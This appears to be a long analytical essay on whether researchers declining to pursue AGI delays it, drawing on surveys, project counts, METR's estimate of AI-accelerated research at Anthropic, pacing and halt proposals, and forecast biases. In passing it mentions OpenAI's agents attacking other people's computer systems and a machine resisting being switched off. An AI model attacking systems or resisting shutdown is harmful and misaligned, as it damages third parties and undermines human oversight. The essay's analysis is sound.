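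Of the respondents, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed, and 25 percent did neither. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI or ask whether respondents wanted to build it. Those who agreed may therefore have had very different machines in mind, and some may work on something else because they expect AGI to arrive without their help.

Respondents who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Two percent of them named hype as their biggest worry about AI, compared with 10 percent of those who disagreed. The survey doesn't show whether researchers dismiss AGI because they are tired of exaggerated claims, or think the claims are exaggerated because they doubt AGI.

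Only 3 percent of all respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, which O'Donovan and colleagues call a corrective to the attention that such risks get from the media and policymakers. The figure might be higher if they had not split similar fears among several categories. Existential risk (3.4 percent), alignment and control (4.0), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0) add up to 12 percent, slightly more than the largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6 percent. The true total may be lower because some answers had more than one code.

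Even at 12 percent, fear of losing control of AI was probably not the usual reason for declining to pursue AGI in 2024. Researchers worried more about what people would do with AI, including misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. The survey took place before employees of the leading companies asked for a way to pace AI research and before OpenAI's agents attacked other people's computer systems, so it might produce different answers today.

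### Counting AGI projects

Another way to measure interest in AGI is to count the projects that aim to build it. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) tried to list every active project to build AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72.

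The second search turned up many projects that the first had missed, so the real growth may be smaller than the apparent 60 percent in three years. Fitzgerald and colleagues treat both totals as minimums. They also relied on the projects' own published descriptions, which aren't always complete. Most of the corporate projects, for example, didn't list profit among their goals.

Both counts give a professor with two students the same weight as OpenAI, so they are a poor guide to how many people were involved. As a rough estimate, if each of the 72 projects had 100 researchers, which is probably generous for 2020, the total would be 7,200 people. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 different authors in their collection of AI papers from January 2020 to February 2024. On these figures, fewer than one AI researcher in twenty was working directly on AGI, a much smaller share than the 23 percent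 who told AAAI that pursuing it should come first.

The share of researchers working toward AGI must be larger now. According to METR's *AGI*, several AI companies have stated that they intend to build it, and those companies have hired thousands of people. But it has become harder to decide whom to count. An engineer who makes ChatGPT answer faster works for a company that wants AGI, and her work brings in revenue that pays for larger models, but she may never have chosen a project because it would lead to AGI. A count that includes her reflects where researchers work more than what they are trying to do.

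### What researchers work on instead

AAAI's report divides AI research into 17 topics, and AGI is one of them. Reasoning is a popular alternative. Of the respondents who answered on it, 79 percent said it was relevant to their own research. Some of this work is on solvers, programs that can provide proofs that language models don't. An engineer describes a circuit and a possible fault as a set of logical conditions, and the solver looks for a combination of inputs that satisfies all of them. If it proves that no such combination exists, the fault can't occur in the circuit as described. Engineers use solvers to check computer chips, software and communication protocols, where they need more than a plausible answer.

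Testing also takes a lot of researchers' time. Of those who answered the questions on evaluation, 90 percent said they spent more than a tenth of their working time on it, and 75 percent agreed that a lack of rigour in testing AI systems was holding back research. Testing is also useful to people who want AGI, since they need to know what their models can do.

Some academics are looking for whatever will replace today's methods. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, propose six directions, after round-table discussions with AAAI Fellows and other researchers. One is quantum AI. The others are:

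| Direction | Idea | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic | Combine neural networks with logic and explicit knowledge | The two represent knowledge in very different ways |
| Neuromorphic | Build low-power hardware that imitates neurons | Results can vary between runs and between machines |
| Embodied | Let robots learn by acting in the physical world | Skills learned in simulation may not transfer to reality |
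| Multi-agent | Have specialised agents work as a team | The agents need ways to communicate and settle conflicts |
| Human-centred | Design AI from the start to work with people | Machines have to understand complex social situations |

Jensen and colleagues want to correct the impression that “AI is done, except for the scaling”. They point out that each earlier approach to AI, such as programs built on expert knowledge, also looked like the final one while it was dominant. Public money had supported each one's successor long before anyone could tell it would win. This is a good argument for funding several approaches at once, though a funder couldn't use it to choose among the six.

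Companies have already taken up some of these ideas. Jensen and colleagues contrast teams of agents with single large language models, but OpenAI has since built large groups of agents out of language models. Companies may take up the other ideas too. A university laboratory that works out how robots can learn from touch might supply a missing part of AGI without adopting the goal, much as the translation researchers behind the transformer did. Only the human-centred direction clearly rejects part of the usual ambition, because it aims to strengthen people's abilities rather than replace them.

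Researchers can also think highly of language models and still work on other kinds of AI. David Danks, a co-author, also co-wrote the 2026 *Nature* comment arguing that current language models already amount to AGI. Someone who believes AGI has arrived may have less reason to pursue it but still want to build systems that use less power or work better with people.

Researchers who set AGI aside are still influenced by it. In the answers to Brooks's theme, 79 percent disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and 74 percent said that hype was driving the directions of research. The second figure deserves some caution because the question asked how the mismatch was hindering research, which presupposes that it was. By contrast, Henry Kautz, who wrote the report's chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate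 the best systems and are a year or two behind the technology. His view has held up well, given what models have done since.

### How the goal moved into a few companies

Researchers who decline to pursue AGI don't remove it from the world, and the work has gathered in companies that can pay for it. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift in the United States and in the field's leading models and conferences:

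| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who went into industry | 21% (2004) | about 70% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

Industry's share of papers grew much more slowly than its share of large models. Universities could still publish plenty of research, but they had almost stopped building the systems closest to AGI. According to Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about the field, industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable new models in 2024.

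Money was the main cause of industry's lead. Times Higher Education's *Academic minds ‘vital’ as fears grow over ‘out of control’ AI* (2023) attributed the lead to seemingly infinite research budgets, and cited an estimate of $91.9 billion for 2022. That figure covers all private investment in AI companies, which spend only part of it on research. Still, no university could have bought the 100,000 chips OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. Companies would probably still have built the largest models even if every computer science professor had wanted AGI in 2020.

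AAAI notes that more and more AI researchers work for companies because computing hardware is easier to get there, and it asks how universities can keep their students and recruit staff. One respondent complained, “My students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs”. Another, in the University College London survey, worried that only the rich could afford the chips for large models and that everyone else was left out of the research.

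Researchers' attitudes may affect who works at these companies more than they affect how much money the companies have. Salvaggio argues that a career in AGI filters out unbelievers, since few students train for work they think impossible or undesirable. Suppose that 23 percent of researchers favour pursuing AGI, as in the AAAI survey, and that they are five times as likely as the others to join a company building it. Supporters would then outnumber the others among recruits by 115 (23 × 5) to 77, making up about 60 percent of the total without anyone having to change their mind.

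The figure of five is invented, and the evidence on the filter is mixed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that respondents in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 percent compared with 4 percent), which would be surprising in a workforce of believers. Most firms that employ AI researchers aren't trying to build AGI, so these answers are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. A survey comparing new employees at frontier labs with classmates who went elsewhere would be a much better test.

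A majority in the University College London survey said that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and most wanted advanced models to be open source. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked how governments should change their funding, respondents favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military uses. The team's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers are concerned about who sets the agenda and want the public involved “downstream, not upstream”. They seem to want decisions moved from companies to researchers more than to the public.

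This complaint is in some tension with the refusal to pursue AGI. People who leave a project have little say in how it proceeds, and a few companies now decide which abilities to develop first, how fast to go and what to disclose. Refusal is only part of the reason, since most academics could never have afforded to take part. The 82 percent of AAAI respondents who wanted privately built AGI to be publicly owned were asking for another way to influence it, one that would require legislation.

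### Did the same attitude delay safety research?

A more serious criticism of the field's caution is that researchers who thought AGI too distant to pursue also thought it too distant to make safe. Part of this is well documented. In AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell write that as early as 1951, Alan Turing expected machines to take control. Such warnings clashed with academics' aversion to speculating about the future. People who studied immediate harms, such as unfair decisions by algorithms, found a bit more support and set up their own conferences. Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio both said the distance to AGI was a reason not to work on its dangers.

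Leaders of the field considered AI safety in 2008 and 2009, through AAAI's panel on long-term futures. By 2016, about half of the machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed wanted society to give AI safety more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that in a 2019 survey of 524 researchers with papers at leading conferences, a strong majority agreed that safety research should have priority. Yet the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, found that safety made up only about 2 percent of AI research between 2017 and 2022.

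Researchers approved of safety work long before many of them did any. AGI seemed far off, which explains some of that gap, but the researchers whom Vael Gates interviewed also had practical reasons. Doctoral students have to publish, and an improvement in machine translation is easier to publish than an idea about controlling a system that doesn't exist. About 58 percent of those who answered AAAI's questions on the subject were also concerned about a lack of resources for research on AI ethics.

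The University College London survey also suggests that researchers don't neglect safety only because they think AGI is far off. If that were the only reason, those who did expect AGI should be very worried. But only 5 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable named alignment or existential risk as their greatest worry, compared with 1 percent of disbelievers.

An earlier start might not have produced useful results. Conitzer and Russell remark that, five years before their report, most researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system by describing in plain English how it should behave. Companies now do this. A safety researcher in 2005 would probably have designed precautions for programs built from logical rules, and much of that work would not have applied to language models. Dario Amodei makes a similar point about studying models too weak to show the problem.

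Some of the central ideas didn't depend on having a strong model, though. Researchers could already see that people are bad at specifying exactly what they want, which Conitzer and Russell call the King Midas problem, and that a machine might resist being switched off. One important method also worked on weak systems. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked more like one. Companies later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions. OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best-known companies pursuing AGI, which suggests that taking the goal seriously led some people to take its dangers seriously too. The method also improved the companies' products, so safety wasn't the only reason to continue the work.

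The delay probably reduced the supply of trained researchers more than it held back methods. A doctorate takes about five years. When Bengio concluded in 2023 that human-level AI might be five to twenty years away, a student who started on safety that autumn would finish around 2028, at the start of his range. If a few dozen more professors had taken up the subject in 2013, their students would have been running laboratories by then.

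Academic safety researchers also now depend on companies, which own the models they most need to study. Conitzer and Russell ask whether universities should get far larger computing budgets or form partnerships with industry, and whether such partnerships would create too great a conflict of interest. A company can withdraw access to its model, so a professor who depends on that access has a reason to be careful about what she publishes.

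## Does declining the goal delay AGI?

How much a researcher delays AGI by declining to pursue it depends on how much her other work contributes to it. Declining makes little difference if a faster graphics chip or a better translation program brings AGI nearly as close as direct pursuit would. If such work contributes almost nothing, widespread refusal could delay AGI by many years.

### From narrow systems to general ones

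Nils Nilsson complained that caution had moved effort from "strong AI" to "weak AI", which suggests that the field would reach human-level machines later than it could have. But some readers of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which quotes the complaint, expected people who kept improving narrow systems to end up with a general one anyway, and not much later than people who set out to build it.

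Others doubted this and gave the example of a self-driving car. The car can find many routes across a city, but if its owner asks it to go from California to Japan, it won't start building a boat. The reply was that car makers would develop this ability in small steps. An improved car might look for a ferry, and a later one might buy a boat. If the boat supplier were also automated and in close contact with the car, the two together would come close to a car that can build a boat.

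Each of these steps makes the car more useful, so a company that only wants to sell cars has a reason to take it. But if engineers have to add ferries, boat dealers and everything else one at a time, they face the effort that Nilsson wanted to avoid with his educable systems. The gradual route works only if they eventually replace the separate additions with a planner that can use any service it finds. OpenAI's agent can book a tennis court without a special program for tennis courts, but that ability came from a language model, and car navigation contributed little to it.

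Chess, which many people once expected to lead to general AI, is a discouraging example too. Chess programs taught engineers how to search huge numbers of positions efficiently, but they shed little light on how strong players group pieces into familiar patterns and consider only a few moves. IBM's *Jeopardy!* system, Watson, relied on different methods from its chess system, Deep Blue, so the move from one game to the other was less steady progress toward generality than it looks.

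### Graphics chips, translation and scaling

The best example on the other side is graphics chips, which advanced AI without being developed for it. Nvidia and its competitors designed them to draw video games, which means doing the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple arithmetic that can run in parallel. In 2009 Andrew Ng and two colleagues at Stanford reported that graphics chips could train one kind of large network up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming cards to train the image-recognition network that convinced much of the field that deep learning worked.

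Gamers had paid for the development of that hardware. No AGI project of the 1990s could have afforded to develop it, and most of the designs on Pei Wang's 2007 list would have made little use of it.

The transformer also came from people with a narrower aim than AGI. The Google researchers who designed it in 2017 wanted a network that translated better and trained faster. Earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. The transformer could process all the words of a training sentence at once, which suited graphics chips well and made much larger networks practical.

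Google had the transformer design, the chips and the money, and it used a transformer called BERT to improve its search results, which was a sensible project for a search company. OpenAI, which had published almost none of the underlying inventions, trained a transformer to predict text in 2018. It made the next version more than ten times larger, and GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger than that.

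It's hard to say how much later models as large as GPT-3 would have appeared if no laboratory had been pursuing AGI. Google trained a model three times the size of GPT-3 in 2022, but it had already seen GPT-3, so we can't infer when it would have done this unprompted. A delay of a few years seems more likely than one of decades, because other companies had the same means to build large models, and improvements in search and translation gave them reasons to do so.

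This history supports each side of the dispute at a different stage. Before 2017, work on games and translation probably contributed more to AGI than the projects that aimed at it. After that, someone had to decide to combine the advances on an expensive scale, and wanting AGI was a good reason to do so.

### Chollet's claim about OpenAI

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning and wants AGI himself, thinks OpenAI's pursuit of AGI delayed it. The headline of Afifi-Sabet (2026), *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, gives his 2024 remark as “OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years.” Chollet made the claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research and that language models had drawn nearly everyone away from other ideas.

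OpenAI could build GPT because Google had published the transformer design. If Google had kept it secret, OpenAI would probably have started later.

The second looks weaker than it did in 2024, now that GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from Chollet's own series. He could fairly answer that today's systems are no longer the text predictors he criticised, since developers now also train them by trial and error to work through problems. But developers built those systems on language models, so the route he thought was a distraction has gone much further than he expected.

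His estimate is also less plausible the sooner one expects AGI. If AGI arrives in 2030, a setback of five to ten years means that it would have arrived between 2020 and 2025 without OpenAI, when nobody had a rival approach close to ready. If it arrives in 2045, it would otherwise have arrived between 2035 and 2040, which is much easier to believe.

OpenAI's success also brought far more money into AI. Suppose language models cut the share of research effort going to other ideas from 50 to 10 percent, while total effort grows tenfold. Other ideas would then get twice as much effort as before. Yann LeCun raised the money for his world models in a market that language models had created.

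### A toy model of refusal

A simple formula makes the disagreement about narrow work easier to see. Let *s* be the share of research effort that aims at AGI, and let *e* be the usefulness of all other work, where 1 means that it helps as much as direct pursuit and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. Then

speed = *s* + (1 − *s*)*e*

Suppose that *s* is 20 percent and AGI is ten years away, and then enough researchers refuse to bring *s* down to 5 percent. If other work is half as useful as direct pursuit, the speed falls from 0.6 to 0.525. The wait grows by a factor of 0.6/0.525, to 11.4 years. The numbers here are invented, and the last column assumes that total research effort doubles every year:

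| Usefulness of other work (*e*) | Speed at *s* = 20% | Speed at *s* = 5% | New wait, constant effort | New wait, effort doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 11.4 years | 10.2 years |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 15 years | 10.6 years |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.0975 | 24.6 years | 11.3 years |

If effort is constant, the answer depends almost entirely on *e*. Someone who thinks of chess programs will choose a low value and conclude that refusal matters a great deal, while someone who thinks of graphics chips will choose a high value and conclude that it matters less.

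If effort doubles every year, *e* hardly matters, because each year adds slightly more work than all the earlier years combined. The work done in *T* years is proportional to speed × (2^*T* − 1), so ten years at the original speed produce 1,023 units. In the bottom row, speed falls by a factor of 2.46, so the field needs as much effort as would have produced about 2,518 units at the original speed, which takes 11.3 years. Even a large loss of speed therefore adds little more than a year. No budget can double forever, though, and if growth stalled early, the waits would move back toward the longer ones.

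A more serious flaw is that the formula adds the two kinds of work, as if enough of one could replace the other. The history of GPT suggests that each needed the other. We can represent this by multiplying them instead, with speed = √(*s*(1 − *s*)). If *s* falls from 20 to 5 percent, a ten-year wait then becomes 18.4 years with constant effort, or 10.9 years if effort doubles every year. Too much concentration also slows the field. If *s* rises from 50 to 90 percent, a ten-year wait becomes 16.7 years with constant effort. Chollet made a similar complaint, but about concentration on language models rather than on AGI as such.

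### How much of the research AI does in 2026

Research effort now comes from AI as well as people. The most detailed evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, the rate since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing,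 headcount and the use of AI.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means AI contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's speed, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

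The figure of two calls for caution. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information “that could accelerate other AI developers”. This partly supports Chollet's first reason, because the company evidently believes secrecy slows its rivals.

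The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The unreleased models make it harder to argue, as one could from the public models alone, that Anthropic had made one big jump and otherwise kept to its old pace.

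A company can double its overall pace only if its researchers speed up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Growth in computing power didn't speed up, so the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
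2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so a pace two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so after months of faster progress they need still more labour to keep it up. Cotra guesses about ten times the original amount.

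Anthropic employees informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to Cotra's result, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by 19 percent. Today's models are far better, but the same bias could inflate the estimates.

Cotra's square root also applies when researchers refuse to work on AGI. If half of a company's researchers resigned and AI kept multiplying the work of the rest by the same factor, labour would halve, but the pace of discovery would fall by only 29 percent, since √0.5 is about 0.71. Capability growth would slow by less, because the company would keep buying chips. The effect would be smaller still if AI could take over some of the departed researchers' work.

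AI companies still need people, however. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that the early answer from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, is "No". This is compatible with METR's finding, since a tool can make researchers much faster long before it can replace them. Resignations will matter less if AI companies come to need fewer people. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion as well.

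### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind gave a different picture of its own research in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found “no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D”. It also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

On November 29, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the interview, adds that Google still has the long-term goal of reaching AGI first and that Kavukcuoglu doesn't intend to remove human oversight completely.

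Both accounts may be true. AI could be doing much of the work while total progress stays on its old trend, if AI is offsetting the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The laboratory also released more models between October and the interview, and may have learned something from building them. But the incentives also differed, because Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of successful releases to a newspaper, whereas finding rapid acceleration in a safety report might have obliged the company to take more precautions. We would have a better idea which account to believe if Google let outsiders examine its data, as Anthropic did.

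OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a graph of how well the company's models predict text after their initial training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover see remarkable acceleration in the graph over the past year or so (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The graph doesn't show how much of that acceleration came from AI, because larger training runs also improve prediction.

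### One researcher's refusal

In the toy model, a single researcher who declines to work on AGI barely delays it. Suppose that 10,000 equally productive people are working directly on AGI and need ten years. If one of them leaves and contributes nothing elsewhere, the wait grows by one part in 10,000, or about nine hours. If effort instead doubles every year, the delay is a little over an hour. The company will probably hire a replacement anyway.

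Researchers aren't equally productive. Assuming constant effort, someone who contributes a hundred times as much as a typical colleague could delay AGI by about five weeks by not pursuing it. Few people can know that they are in this position, and the inventors of the transformer probably didn't.

A well-known researcher may have more influence by explaining a decision not to work on AGI than by withholding the work. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 at age 75, the attention his warnings received almost certainly mattered more than the work Google lost. A researcher can also have good reasons to refuse that are unrelated to delay, such as not wanting to take part in something she thinks is wrong.

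### One company's delay

A company can withhold far more effort than one person can, but the effect depends on what it stops doing and on its rivals. Anthropic has postponed its next training run, and Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, estimate that a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They think their model's estimate is slightly too low.

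Anthropic's six-week postponement of the training run amounts to a delay of a few days because its research continues. Staff can keep testing ideas and use the better methods when training starts. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which also included Amodei's proposals for legislation.

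The AI Futures Project expects more from rules that make companies wait before they use each new model for research:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model improvement, from January 2027 | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later |

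Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers carry on during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one, and this limits the delay. Amodei hoped that pacing might gain a year or two, but on these figures his waiting period would gain much less.

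All these estimates come from one model, and its makers want a much bigger slowdown than Amodei does. They also give wide ranges around the medians. The order of the measures is more believable than the exact number of days, because a delay is worth more if it slows the research itself.

Competition limits how much one company can delay AGI, even by stopping completely. If the leading company would reach AGI in 36 months and the runner-up in 38, the leader's permanent withdrawal would delay AGI by two months. The delay would be shorter if the runner-up hired the leader's staff and bought its chips, and longer if the runner-up responded by slowing down too.

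### A coordinated halt

An agreement among all the leading developers would avoid this problem, and it could also stop the growth in effort that makes delays so short in the toy model. The mildest version would limit how much research companies may do. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies move most of their computing power from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research, and that they disclose how they use it, with independent auditors checking the disclosures. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

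In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64 percent of its computing power in capabilities research. By Cotra's square-root rule, cutting that share to 15 percent would reduce the pace of discovery by about half, even if nobody resigned. Any plausible number of individual refusals would have a much smaller effect. Larsen and Dean still think one year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up something more durable.

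Pachocki proposes that developers agree to limit how well their models predict text until people can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen and colleagues like the idea but think companies could get around the limits. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse and might stay within the limits, but it could still be extremely capable.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and propose an international agreement led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe applications available.

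A halt delays AGI by roughly as long as it lasts, minus the time saved by any progress made during it. That progress could be considerable. Suppose an agreement limits the size of training runs, and a dangerous model would need nine times the permitted computing power. If better methods cut the requirement by two thirds each year, the dangerous model will fit within the limit after two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. They put verification at the centre of the agreement because the United States and China don't trust each other, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people working on better methods than a building full of chips.

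## What researchers' attitudes do to forecasts

Researchers' attitudes toward AGI can affect when people expect it to arrive, even though one person's refusal to work on it barely changes when it does. Most published forecasts come from people who work on AI, and attitudes can affect those forecasts in three ways: optimists are more likely to join AGI projects, people with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey or make a public prediction, and people in different specialties see different evidence.

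### Who joins AGI projects

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public predictions made since 2000. For each one, AI Impacts worked out the first year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Other people | 6 | 2101 |

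AGI researchers' median predicted date for human-level AI was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. The gap was about five years among the most optimistic in each group and at least 60 years among the least optimistic. The samples are tiny, and the predictions were made over a period of at least 12 years.

A gap like this can appear even if nobody knows more than anyone else. Suppose researchers' guesses about when AGI will arrive are spread evenly from 10 to 100 years away, so that the median is 55. If everyone who guesses less than 40 years joins an AGI project, the median is 25 years inside those projects and 70 outside them. AGI researchers would then sound more optimistic than the others only because of who chose to join.

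AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AGI researchers were such a small minority that their absence hardly changed the median of other researchers' forecasts, and that most of the distortion should be in AGI researchers' own forecasts. AI Impacts estimates this distortion at two decades at most, but can't rule out that AGI researchers knew more. The next ten years will help settle this, because if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, the AGI researchers of the 2000s will have been right about the date, even though most of their designs failed.

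### A comparison that went wrong

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and reported that experts did no better than amateurs. Both groups favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 "expert" predictions and 13 of the other 33. One popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make a person's work sound relevant but too far off to embarrass them during their career.

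A test of 55 predictions did not support the joke that AI researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison of experts with amateurs turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column that was supposed to identify experts actually recorded how each person had justified the prediction. Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field:

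| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

Forecasts do differ by field, but this doesn't make any group accurate. Armstrong and Sotala's other argument, which the error doesn't affect, is that people become good at judgments when they quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters learn this every day, while someone who forecasts AGI may wait a whole career.

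They also distinguished progress by "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People can predict the first kind fairly well. Their example of the second was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, whose age suggested that nobody was about to prove it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI in November 2026. If companies can now buy some insights with computing power, some progress that used to be unpredictable may become easier to predict.

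### Who answers

Someone who thinks AI is imminent has more reason to announce it than someone who thinks it is a century away. MIRI considers this a probable flaw in the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used, and says that several early surveys reached mostly enthusiasts. Donald Michie's survey from the 1970s suggests how large the effect can be. The well-known predictions from before 1980 put AI too early. Michie surveyed roughly ten times as many people as had made those predictions, and most of them didn't expect human-level AI by 2014.

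Inviting a whole field to answer a survey doesn't remove selection bias. If half of all researchers expect AGI within thirty years, and 20 percent of that half respond compared with 10 percent of the rest, two thirds of the responses will come from people who expect AGI within thirty years. The bias can also run the other way, as it may have in the AAAI survey, because researchers who are sick of hype also have a reason to respond.

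In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey is the largest of its kind but is now mostly of historical interest. RAND cites its median forecasts of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The first date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so many respondents were probably reacting to new models that the earlier respondents hadn't anticipated.

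The two medians are 69 years apart, so anyone quoting either should be careful. The later date came from a question about automating every occupation. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption by businesses doesn't explain the gap, because both questions asked what would be feasible. Perhaps the word "task" makes people think of writing code, and "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a nursery teacher. The wording may affect the forecasts more than another decade of evidence would. Pooling the two sets of answers gives 2073.

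*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025, journal version) warns that its respondents' expertise in AI research doesn't make them experts in forecasting it.

### A panel from 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a more recent source from the Forecasting Research Institute, presents the answers that a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters gave between April 20 and May 11. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The superforecasters have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

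The panel's definition of AGI is strict. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The institute asked whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, when.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
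|---|---|---|
| Chance before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |

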